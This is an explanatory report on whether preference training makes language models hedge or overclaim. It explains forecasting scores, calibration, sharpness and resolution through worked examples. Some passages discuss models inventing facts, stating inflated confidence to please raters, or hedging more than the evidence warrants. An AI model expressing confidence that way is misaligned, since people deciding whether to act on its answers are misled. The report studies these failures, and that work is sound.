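# Does Preference Training Trade Sharpness for Safety in How Language Models Express Uncertainty?

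## What is preference training, and how does a model express uncertainty?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, a stage called post-training. In one part of this stage, called preference training, people compare answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT.

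People like an answer for many reasons, including whether it is true and how confident it sounds. Preference training could therefore change how a model expresses uncertainty even when it doesn't change the model's knowledge. That would matter to anyone deciding whether to act on an answer.

### How preference training works

Preference training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta with more than 15 trillion tokens of training text and a vocabulary of 128,000. Training minimises the average loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually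 came next. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. At this stage, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually follows the preceding text.

But these odds describe text, not the world. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

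A base model also doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

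Supervised fine-tuning closes much of that gap. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers continue the same next-token training on those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 13,000 prompts at this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models whose training method became standard.

Judging answers is often easier than writing them, so the next step is to collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater says which is better. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt is about how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The rater prefers a polite apology with a new deadline to advice to "just say you were busy." Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time,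 which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the comparisons are noisy before any model learns from them.

The comparisons then train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. To connect those numbers to people's choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the study of how people choose between options. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

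$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The loss for each comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

which comes to 0.13 if the answer the rater chose is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Minimising this loss pulls the scores into line with the raters' choices.

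Truth affects this calculation only through the raters' judgments. If raters cannot tell a correct date from a wrong one, their comparisons carry no information about which date was right, even though they can always tell a firm sentence from a doubtful one.

Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and it becomes unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. The developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

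$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the fine-tuned model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the first model's probabilities have moved from the second's. A large β keeps the two close, and a small β leaves more room to chase reward. This problem has an exact solution:

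$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula can affect expressions of doubt. Suppose someone asks when Cómbita, a town in Colombia, was founded. The starting model is equally likely to write "Cómbita dates from 1586" and "Cómbita probably dates from 1586, but I am not sure". Raters prefer the plain sentence 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of one point. With β at 0.5, the optimal model writes the plain sentence 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes the plain sentence more than 22,000 times for each time it writes the qualified one. If raters had preferred the qualified sentence by the same margin, the plain one would have nearly disappeared. Real training runs only approach this optimum, but a mild preference among raters can still lead a model to use one phrasing almost every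 time, even though the evidence about Cómbita has not changed.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it, rearranged the solution above to express an answer's reward in terms of the ratio of its probabilities under the new and the starting model. They could then train the language model directly on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

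Preference training is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems. He also describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Comparing a base model with a finished product therefore measures the combined effect of all these steps. To attribute a change to preference training, researchers need to compare the model just before and just after that step.

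### Three channels of uncertainty

A model's uncertainty about an answer can show in three places.

One measure of a model's uncertainty is the answer probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. In a multiple-choice test, this can be just the probability of the letter C. Longer answers need some adjustment, because multiplying many probabilities together makes any long answer look doubtful. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Another approach is to sample many answers to the same question and see how often they contradict the original one, which is how *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines a model's intrinsic uncertainty. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*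 (2022) uses a variant of the answer probability. It asks the model for 952 − 55, appends a true-or-false question to the model's answer of 897, and measures the probability of the token "True".

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal that exists by construction. Other signals must be prompted for or interpreted. But chatbot users see only the text.

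Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "medium confidence". The model generates it like any other text, even though it looks like a reading from an instrument. Training can therefore make the token "90" more or less likely, just as it can favour a polite opening.

The third channel is the wording of the answer, such as "I think", "probably" or "it might have been". One answer can mix firm and doubtful claims. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives the example of a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician without hedging and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure."

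Such words are hard to convert into numbers. According to the studies that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Tao and colleagues had a second language model score how uncertain each answer sounded, so the scores also depend on how that model interprets wording. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more basic concern that both stated numbers and wording may reflect a style of communication the model has learned rather than how uncertain it is. A qualifier that matches real uncertainty is accurate, so hedging is a fault only when a model qualifies a claim, or moves a forecast towards 50%, further than the evidence warrants.

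The three channels can disagree about a single answer. In the Cómbita example, the model might give 1586 a probability of 45% but write "90%" when asked for its confidence as a number (both figures are invented). Its answer might read, "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586." That sentence comes from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), where five people rated how much confidence it conveyed. Their ratings ranged from 60 to 80 out of 100 and averaged 70. The same answer would then have a confidence of 45, 90 or 70, depending on the channel. A finding about one channel may not hold for the others, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every evaluation to state which signal it tests.

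### Calibration and sharpness

Two ideas from weather forecasting help in judging such numbers. In a town where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every morning. Another looks at the sky and announces 80% on half of the mornings and 20% on the rest. Over 100 days, it rains on 40 of the 50 days when the second forecaster said 80%, and on 10 of the 50 days when they said 20%.

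Both forecasters are calibrated, because rain follows each forecast as often as the forecast implies. Only the second helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the extreme example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who gives 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated there, but a forecaster who always gives 50% is also calibrated in the long run.

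The forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how far forecasts lie from the base rate (the overall frequency of rain, here 50%). In the first town, the constant forecaster's sharpness is zero, while the other's forecasts all lie 30 points from the base rate. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be calculated before the outcomes are known, but it isn't evidence of skill. Someone who tossed a coin each morning to choose between 80% and 20% would be just as sharp but poorly calibrated, because it would rain on about half the days in each group. Sharpness is valuable when the outcomes match the forecasts, and decomposing a forecasting score shows whether they do.

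Language models can behave like either forecaster. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

### Three rival hypotheses

In this report's question, "safety" means giving answers that are hard to fault, not preventing harm. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is playing safe in this sense, because no single day can prove the forecast wrong.

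One hypothesis is that preference training makes models hedge in the same way. Raters can mark down a false date but find little to mark down in a vague sentence, so vague answers would get fewer bad ratings and training would favour them. The models' confidence should then move closer to the base rate. They might still look well calibrated, as the 50% forecaster does, so a test of calibration alone could miss the loss of sharpness.

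The opposite hypothesis is that preference training makes models overclaim. Raters who cannot check a claim may take a confident tone as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models cause the problem by favouring high stated confidence regardless of the quality of the answer. Stated confidence would then move towards the extremes without any gain in knowledge, and calibration would worsen. This would be nearly the reverse of trading sharpness for safety, because answers would become sharper but easier to prove wrong.

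Training may also have both effects, but in different settings. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT still makes simple mistakes, including that it can "make up facts" and "give long hedging answers to simple questions". The direction of the effect could depend on the channel, the subject or what raters can check. A model might write "90%" when someone asks for a number but heavily qualify the same claim in an essay. An average over all settings could then be near zero and hide two large changes in opposite directions.

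## How do scoring rules separate calibration from informativeness?

The rival hypotheses about preference training differ on whether it worsens the match between a model's probabilities and the facts, and on whether it makes those probabilities less useful for telling true claims from false ones. An overall forecasting score combines these two qualities. Meteorologists found a way to separate them that works on any set of probabilities with known outcomes, whether from a person or a language model.

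### The Brier score and the log score

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim the probability *p* of being true. Let *y* be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between the two:

$$(p-y)^2$$

A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and the score usually reported is an average over many claims.

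The log score, or log loss, applies the loss from next-token training to the truth of a claim. If *p* is the reported probability that the claim is true, the loss is −ln *p* for a true claim and −ln(1 − *p*) for a false one. A report of 80% therefore gives a loss of 0.22 if the claim is true and 1.61 if it is false. Log loss differs most from the Brier score near certainty. The Brier score for a single claim can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. For a false claim, the log loss is 4.61 at a reported probability of 99% and 9.21 at 99.99%.

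Both scores are proper. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a rule strictly proper if only one report gives the best expected score, namely the probability the forecaster believes. A little algebra shows this for the Brier score. If the forecaster believes the claim has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

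The last term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by setting *p* equal to *q*.

Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. If the penalty is the gap |*p* − *y*|, someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% and only 0.20 for reporting 100%. The rule therefore favors overclaiming, which matters if developers use a score as a training reward.

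### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard decomposition of the Brier score in 1973. It applies the algebra above to one group of claims at a time.

Suppose a forecaster judges *n* claims using only a few different probabilities, and we group the claims by the probability they were given. Group *k* has $n_k$ claims, each given probability $p_k$, and a share $o_k$ of them turn out true. The share of all *n* claims that turn out true is the base rate, $\bar{o}$.

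Within a group, the true claims each score $(1-p_k)^2$ and the false ones each score $p_k^2$. Their average has the same form as the expected score above, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief:

$$o_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-o_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

Averaging over the groups, with each group weighted by its size, gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-o_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

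The second sum is the score that would remain if every report matched the frequency in its group. It splits again, because the weighted average of the $o_k$ is the base rate:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,o_k(1-o_k) = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-\bar{o})^2$$

Putting this into the previous line gives Murphy's identity:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

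The reliability term measures calibration error, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in how often their claims are true, and higher resolution lowers the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, which the forecaster cannot change.

The reports $p_k$ appear only in the reliability term, so resolution depends on how the forecaster groups claims, not on the probability it reports for each group.

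Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a practical way to calculate the terms. It compares three sets of forecasts: the issued forecasts, a recalibrated set that replaces each forecast with the observed frequency, and a set that gives the base rate every time. Reliability is the issued forecasts' score minus the recalibrated forecasts' score. Resolution is the base-rate forecasts' score minus the recalibrated forecasts' score, and uncertainty is the base-rate forecasts' score. The method also works for other scores because none of its steps are specific to the Brier score.

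### The log-score version

The log score splits in the same way. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with frequency *o* is now its entropy,

$$H(o) = -o\ln o-(1-o)\ln(1-o)$$

and the average log loss within a group is

$$-o_k\ln p_k-(1-o_k)\ln(1-p_k) = \mathrm{KL}(o_k\,\|\,p_k) + H(o_k)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that also keeps a model close to its starting point during preference training. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

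$$\mathrm{KL}(o\,\|\,p) = o\ln\frac{o}{p} + (1-o)\ln\frac{1-o}{1-p}$$

It is zero when the report matches the frequency and positive otherwise. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{log loss} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}(o_k\,\|\,p_k)}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{I(p;y)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The middle term is the mutual information between reports and outcomes. It equals $H(\bar{o})$ minus the average of $H(o_k)$, and it measures the average amount by which a forecaster's report reduces a reader's uncertainty about whether the claim is true.

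DeGroot and Fienberg proved that any proper score for yes-or-no events splits into calibration and what they call refinement, which combines resolution and uncertainty. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the three-term version to events with any finite number of outcomes.

For a language model, the "claim" can be that its answer is correct. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) decomposes both scores in this way for a classifier's confidence in its top answer. The base rate is then the model's accuracy, so comparing two models' scores can be misleading. A model that is right half the time has a Brier uncertainty of 0.25, while one that is right 90% of the time has 0.09. This difference favors the second model's Brier score even if neither model's confidence helps distinguish its right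 answers from its wrong ones. The second model's maximum possible resolution is also lower, because resolution can't exceed uncertainty.

### One body of knowledge, several ways to report it

Suppose a forecaster can sort 100 claims, half of them true, into two groups of 50. In the likely group, 40 claims are true, and in the unlikely group, 10 are. The forecaster has no other information about which claims are true.

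A forecaster with this knowledge could report it accurately, overclaim, hedge or say 50% every time. The table compares these four policies with the reports of a second forecaster, who is calibrated but knows less. This forecaster's two groups of 50 are 70% and 30% true.

| Forecaster | Reports | Brier score | Reliability (Brier) | Resolution (Brier) | Log loss | Reliability (log) | Resolution (log) |
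|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reporter | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Overclaimer | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.640 | 0.140 | 0.193 |
| Hedger | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.592 | 0.092 | 0.193 |
| Constant forecaster | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Less informed forecaster | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.082 |

The accurate reporter's groups each lie 30 points from the base rate, so the Brier resolution is 0.3², or 0.09, and the score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The overclaimer and the hedger use the same groups, so they have the same resolution and differ only in calibration error. The overclaimer's reports are 15 points off, which adds 0.0225 to the score, and the hedger's are 20 points off, which adds 0.04.

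The overclaimer therefore beats the hedger on the Brier score but loses on the log score. The Brier score penalizes only the distance between the reported probability and the actual frequency, in either direction. The log score adds a steep penalty near certainty: a false claim made at 95% has a log loss of 3.00, compared with 0.92 at 60%. If the overclaimer reported 100% and 0%, its Brier score would be 0.20, the same as the hedger's, but its log loss would be infinite.

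The less informed forecaster's rank also depends on the scoring rule. This forecaster has a worse Brier score than the overclaimer (0.21 against 0.1825) but a better log score (0.611 against 0.640). Yet the overclaimer clearly knows more, and could imitate the less informed forecaster by randomly moving one claim in six from each group to the other, which would produce groups that are 70% and 30% true. Reversing that process would require new information. Bröcker, following DeGroot and Fienberg, calls a forecaster who can imitate another in this way "sufficient" for the other, and proves that the imitator's resolution is at least as high. But he warns that overall scores may not follow that order when forecasts are badly calibrated, because calibration error can outweigh the extra information.

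Even the ranking of two forecasters by resolution can depend on the score when they know different things. For example, a specialist might know for certain whether each of 30 of the 100 claims is true (15 are, 15 are not) and have no idea about the other 70. The specialist reports 100%, 0% or 50% and is calibrated. The specialist's Brier resolution is 0.075, below the accurate reporter's 0.09, but the log resolution is 0.208, above the accurate reporter's 0.193. Neither forecaster has the information to reproduce the other's reports. Bröcker thought it plausible that rankings would depend on the score in such cases, and this example shows that they can.

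A researcher who compares a base model with its preference-trained version on a single score may find an improvement or a decline, depending on the score, even when both can tell exactly the same claims apart. Comparing calibration and informativeness separately shows what changed.

### Lost sharpness and lost resolution

The hedger has lost sharpness. Their reports lie 10 points from the base rate, while the evidence supports 30. A reader who takes the numbers at face value and acts only on claims with at least a 75% chance of being true would never act on the hedger's advice, although 80% of the claims in the likely group are true.

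But the hedger's forecasts still contain the information. The hedger has moved every belief two-thirds of the way towards 50%, and a reader who has seen enough past outcomes can reverse this by reading 60% as 80% and 40% as 20%. This recovers the accurate reporter's score in full. DeGroot and Fienberg describe how, in general, someone who knows a forecaster's record but nothing about the weather can correct the forecasts and outscore the original forecaster. The correction removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement part of the score unchanged.

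People often make such corrections on the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number, and Platt scaling also adds a constant. For the hedger, multiplying by 3.42 turns 60% into 80% and 40% into 20%. For the overclaimer, the multiplier is 0.47.

In *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, Foulley (2021) fitted a correction of this kind to forecasts of 384 Champions League matches. For home wins, the multiplier was 1.11 and the constant −0.26, which would turn a 63% forecast into about 58%.

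Averaging forecasts, which DeGroot and Fienberg warn about, can also produce reversible shading. Suppose one forecaster always knows whether it will rain and says 100% or 0%, and another always gives the base rate, here 50%. Both are calibrated. Their average is 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. These averaged forecasts are badly calibrated but still separate wet days from dry ones perfectly.

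A forecaster loses resolution by reporting different beliefs as the same probability. Suppose the forecaster could split the likely group into 25 claims of which 24 are true and 25 of which 16 are true, and the unlikely group into 25 claims of which 9 are true and 25 of which 1 is true. Reporting 96%, 64%, 36% and 4% would give a Brier score of 0.134 and a resolution of 0.116. Reporting 80% for the whole likely group and 20% for the whole unlikely group would lower the resolution to 0.09 and worsen the Brier score to 0.16. The forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated, but a reader who sees "80%" couldn't tell whether the claim came from the 96% subgroup or the 64% one.

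Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give this loss its own term. They write the average score as

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} + \text{information lost in the report} + \text{what the evidence leaves open}$$

For the Brier score, the middle term is the average squared difference between the outcome frequency for a given report and the probability that the forecaster's full evidence supports. In the example above, it is 0.0256, the difference between 0.16 and 0.1344. For the log score, it is the mutual information between evidence and outcome that the report does not capture. Recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration term, so recovering lost information requires a different report or access to what the forecaster knew before making the report. A model's answer probability might provide that access when its stated confidence does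 not, since the two can differ.

The constant forecaster in the table is the extreme case. Its miscalibration is zero, but because it always gives the same probability, its Brier resolution is also zero, out of a possible 0.09 from separating the two groups.

Hedging can harm calibration or informativeness. If a forecaster shades every report by the same rule, and the rule gives different beliefs different reports, a correction can recover the original beliefs. But suppose the forecaster reports 60% for 25 claims that deserve 80%, because they concern a sensitive subject, and also for 25 ordinary claims that deserve 60%. On average, 70% of these claims will come true. Changing every 60% report to 70% would fix the calibration, but it wouldn't show which claims deserved 80%.

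Reporting probabilities in coarse categories also hides differences between beliefs. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, mention a European seasonal forecasting system that issued its temperature probabilities in seven categories, the widest of which ran from 70% to 100%. A user who saw only the category could not distinguish a 72% chance from a 98% chance.

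Correcting a forecaster also takes data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the correction on cases not used to train the forecaster, because otherwise the calibration will look better than it is. Pohle (2020) notes in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that the correction requires exact knowledge of the forecaster's systematic mistakes, and that structural change can make past mistakes a poor guide. A language model might hedge medical claims differently from historical ones, so a correction fitted to one subject may not work for the other.

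### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose the well-known rule that forecasters should maximise sharpness "subject to calibration." They were studying forecasts of quantities such as wind speed, where each forecast is a probability distribution and a sharper one is more concentrated.

Gneiting and colleagues tested a popular calibration check, which records where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, for example at the 10th or the 85th percentile. Over many good forecasts, these positions should spread evenly from 0 to 100. They simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of four forecasters. One knew the current state of the atmosphere and used it perfectly, while another ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. The other two added errors to their forecasts.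 All four produced an essentially even spread, so the check could not identify the best forecaster. Sharpness could separate the informed forecaster from the one who never changed the forecast.

For yes-or-no claims, the Murphy identity shows why this rule works. When forecasts are calibrated, each report $p_k$ equals the frequency $o_k$, so resolution becomes

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar{o})^2$$

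This is the variance of the forecasts, one measure of sharpness. Among calibrated forecasters on the same claims, the one whose forecasts have the highest variance therefore has the best Brier score.

When forecasts are not calibrated, their variance no longer shows how much information they contain. The overclaimer, the accurate reporter and the hedger all have the same knowledge, but the variances of their forecasts are 0.2025, 0.09 and 0.01. This matters for language models because *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) uses the variance of a model's stated confidence to measure how informative it is, and justifies this with the Brier decomposition. The variance is a fair guide to information for a calibrated model, but an overconfident model scores higher because of its overconfidence.

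Pohle proposes replacing sharpness with resolution. Hardly any real forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so he recommends minimising miscalibration and maximising resolution together, and notes that a forecaster may have to trade one against the other. Gneiting and colleagues' rule is the special case in which miscalibration is zero.

Pohle also applied the decomposition to economists' forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their forecasts of inflation and growth for the next quarter were much worse than those for the current quarter. He found no sign of miscalibration in either, so the whole decline came from lower resolution, which a calibration test would not have detected.

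Authors use "sharpness" for at least three quantities. Foulley, like this report, uses it for the spread of the forecasts. Bröcker notes that resolution is also called "sharpness," and *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) treats the two words as synonyms. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, follows a usage from 1963 in which sharpness is the expected variance of the outcome once the forecast is known. That quantity equals uncertainty minus resolution, so a lower value means more information. The overclaimer's sharpness would be 0.2025 as spread, 0.09 as resolution and 0.16 as expected variance. A claim that training raised or lowered a model's sharpness is therefore ambiguous unless the paper gives its formula.

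### How AUROC relates to resolution

Many studies of language models report AUROC instead of resolution. AUROC is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half.

In the worked example, 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones are in the likely group. A random true claim outranks a random false one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.32. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The accurate reporter, the overclaimer and the hedger all get 0.80, the less informed forecaster gets 0.70, and the constant forecaster gets 0.50.

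Like resolution, AUROC does not depend on the exact numbers reported. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that remapping the reports without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, apart from any new ties. Uniform shading alone therefore cannot explain a fall in AUROC after preference training. Either the model now reports some different beliefs with the same confidence, or it ranks claims in a worse order, or it has less information about which claims are true.

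AUROC and resolution give different results when the forecasts are in the wrong order. Pohle describes a forecaster who knows the right signal but always reverses its sign. In the worked example, this would mean reporting 20% for the likely group and 80% for the unlikely one. The AUROC falls to 0.20 and the Brier score is a very poor 0.52. Resolution stays at 0.09, because a reader who knows about the reversal can still use the reports.

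AUROC is also a poor measure of how far apart the forecasts are for events that happen and events that don't. Foulley's football forecasts had an AUROC of 0.795 for home wins and 0.622 for draws. By one method of estimation, resolution was 26% of the uncertainty for home wins but only 2% for draws. The draw forecasts tended to rank matches in the right order, but the differences were too small to be very informative. The average forecast of a draw was 22.3% for matches that ended in one and 20.2% for matches that did not.

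### What binning does to the estimates

Murphy's identity is exact when a forecaster uses a few fixed probabilities. A model's answer probabilities can take thousands of values, so hardly any two claims have the same one. Researchers usually group the probabilities into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and the choice of bins changes the measured calibration and informativeness.

Stephenson and colleagues show that binning forecasts adds two terms to the decomposition of the Brier score, one for how much forecasts vary within a bin and one for how well that variation tracks the outcomes. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With only a few wide bins, the sum of the usual three terms exceeded the true score by up to 25%, mainly because binning understated resolution.

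Narrow bins inflate the estimate of resolution. With one claim per bin, the observed frequency in each bin is either 0 or 1, so estimated resolution equals uncertainty, its maximum, even if the forecasts are random. The error is smaller with more claims per bin, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities at random to 500 claims, half of them true, and the claims are sorted into 20 bins of 25. The true resolution is zero, but the estimate will average 0.0095 because some bins will contain more true claims than others by luck.

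Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, measured this bias by simulating 100 sets of 250 forecasts. Each forecast could take only six values, so binning was unnecessary. The standard method overstated both reliability and resolution by about 0.003, which was 11% of the true resolution. A correction by Ferro and Fricker reduced the average error in resolution to about 0.0003.

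Foulley's results for forecasts of draws show how much the choice of bins can matter with real data. Fixed bins gave a reliability term (the calibration error) of 0.0010 and a resolution of 0.0036. Isotonic regression, which chooses its own bins so that observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise, gave 0.0099 and 0.0125. For the same forecasts, the reliability term is about ten times as large and the resolution more than three times as large. The difference between the two terms hardly changes, because it always equals uncertainty minus the Brier score, and neither depends on the bins.

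Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common calibration measure for language models, has no such anchor. It averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy over bins, and Yang and colleagues point out that it is sensitive to the number and placement of those bins. They used 20 bins and added a smoothed version of ECE as a check. A comparison of a model before and after preference training should use the same questions and method for both versions. Even then, if training pushes most of the model's confidence reports into two or three bins, the bias will differ between the two versions, because the earlier version's many thinly filled bins will add more spurious resolution to its estimate.

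## How can a model look calibrated while saying little?

A model that answers 83% of a test correctly can get a perfect ECE by writing "83%" after every answer, because confidence and accuracy match in the only bin it uses. But its confidence has no resolution, meaning it doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is therefore just the uncertainty term, *a*(1 − *a*) for accuracy *a*, or 0.141 here. At the same accuracy, calibrated confidence that does help tell them apart should get a lower, and therefore better, Brier score.

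### Passing the test without knowledge

A constant report works only if the forecaster knows the base rate. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing it. Someone who knows nothing about the weather except the outcomes of past days can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days, even if an opponent picks the sequence to make the forecaster fail.

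The forecaster has to randomise. Otherwise, an opponent who knows the method could make the forecasts miscalibrated by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry whenever the forecast is 50% or more. The theorem holds even if the opponent knows the method, as long as they don't know the result of today's coin toss.

Foster later found a short proof. The forecaster divides the scale into ten ranges (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and always forecasts a midpoint, such as 45%. For each midpoint, the forecaster tracks how far the number of rainy days is above or below what the range allows. If it rained on 8 of the 10 days with a 45% forecast, the range allowed at most 5, so the surplus is 3. If it rained on 4 of the 10 days with a 55% forecast, the range required at least 5, so the shortfall is 1.

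If some midpoint has neither a surplus nor a shortfall, the forecaster uses it. If every midpoint has one or the other, the 5% forecast must have a surplus and the 95% forecast a shortfall, because the frequency of rain can't be below 0% or above 100%. Some neighbouring pair of midpoints must therefore have a surplus at the lower one and a shortfall at the higher one. The forecaster chooses between those two at random, with weighted probabilities.

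In the example, the forecaster picks 45% with probability 1/4 and 55% with probability 3/4. A wet day adds 0.5 to the surplus at 45% or takes 0.5 off the shortfall at 55%, depending on the forecast, and a dry day does the reverse. Before today's forecast, the squares of the two tallies add up to 10. Afterward, their expected sum is 10.25 whether or not it rains, so the opponent's choice doesn't affect it.

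In general, the expected sum of squares grows by at most 1 a day, so after *T* days the tallies are no larger than about √*T*, and their size relative to *T* shrinks toward zero. With ten ranges, the expected total of the tallies divided by the number of days is at most √(10/*T*), or about 3 percentage points after 10,000 days. Given enough time, narrower ranges bring the forecasts arbitrarily close to perfect calibration.

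The method guarantees a small reliability term but no particular level of resolution. A language model taking a fixed test couldn't use it, because the model doesn't learn the outcomes along the way. But the theorem still shows that good calibration alone is no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the subject.

### Calibeating

Foster and Hart studied the opposite problem, in which a forecaster knows something but reports it badly. Their "calibeating" method treats the original forecasts as labels. It replaces a forecast of 60%, for example, with the share of past "60%" days on which it rained. For the hedger in the earlier example, who reports 60% when the evidence supports 80%, the new forecast soon settles near 80%.

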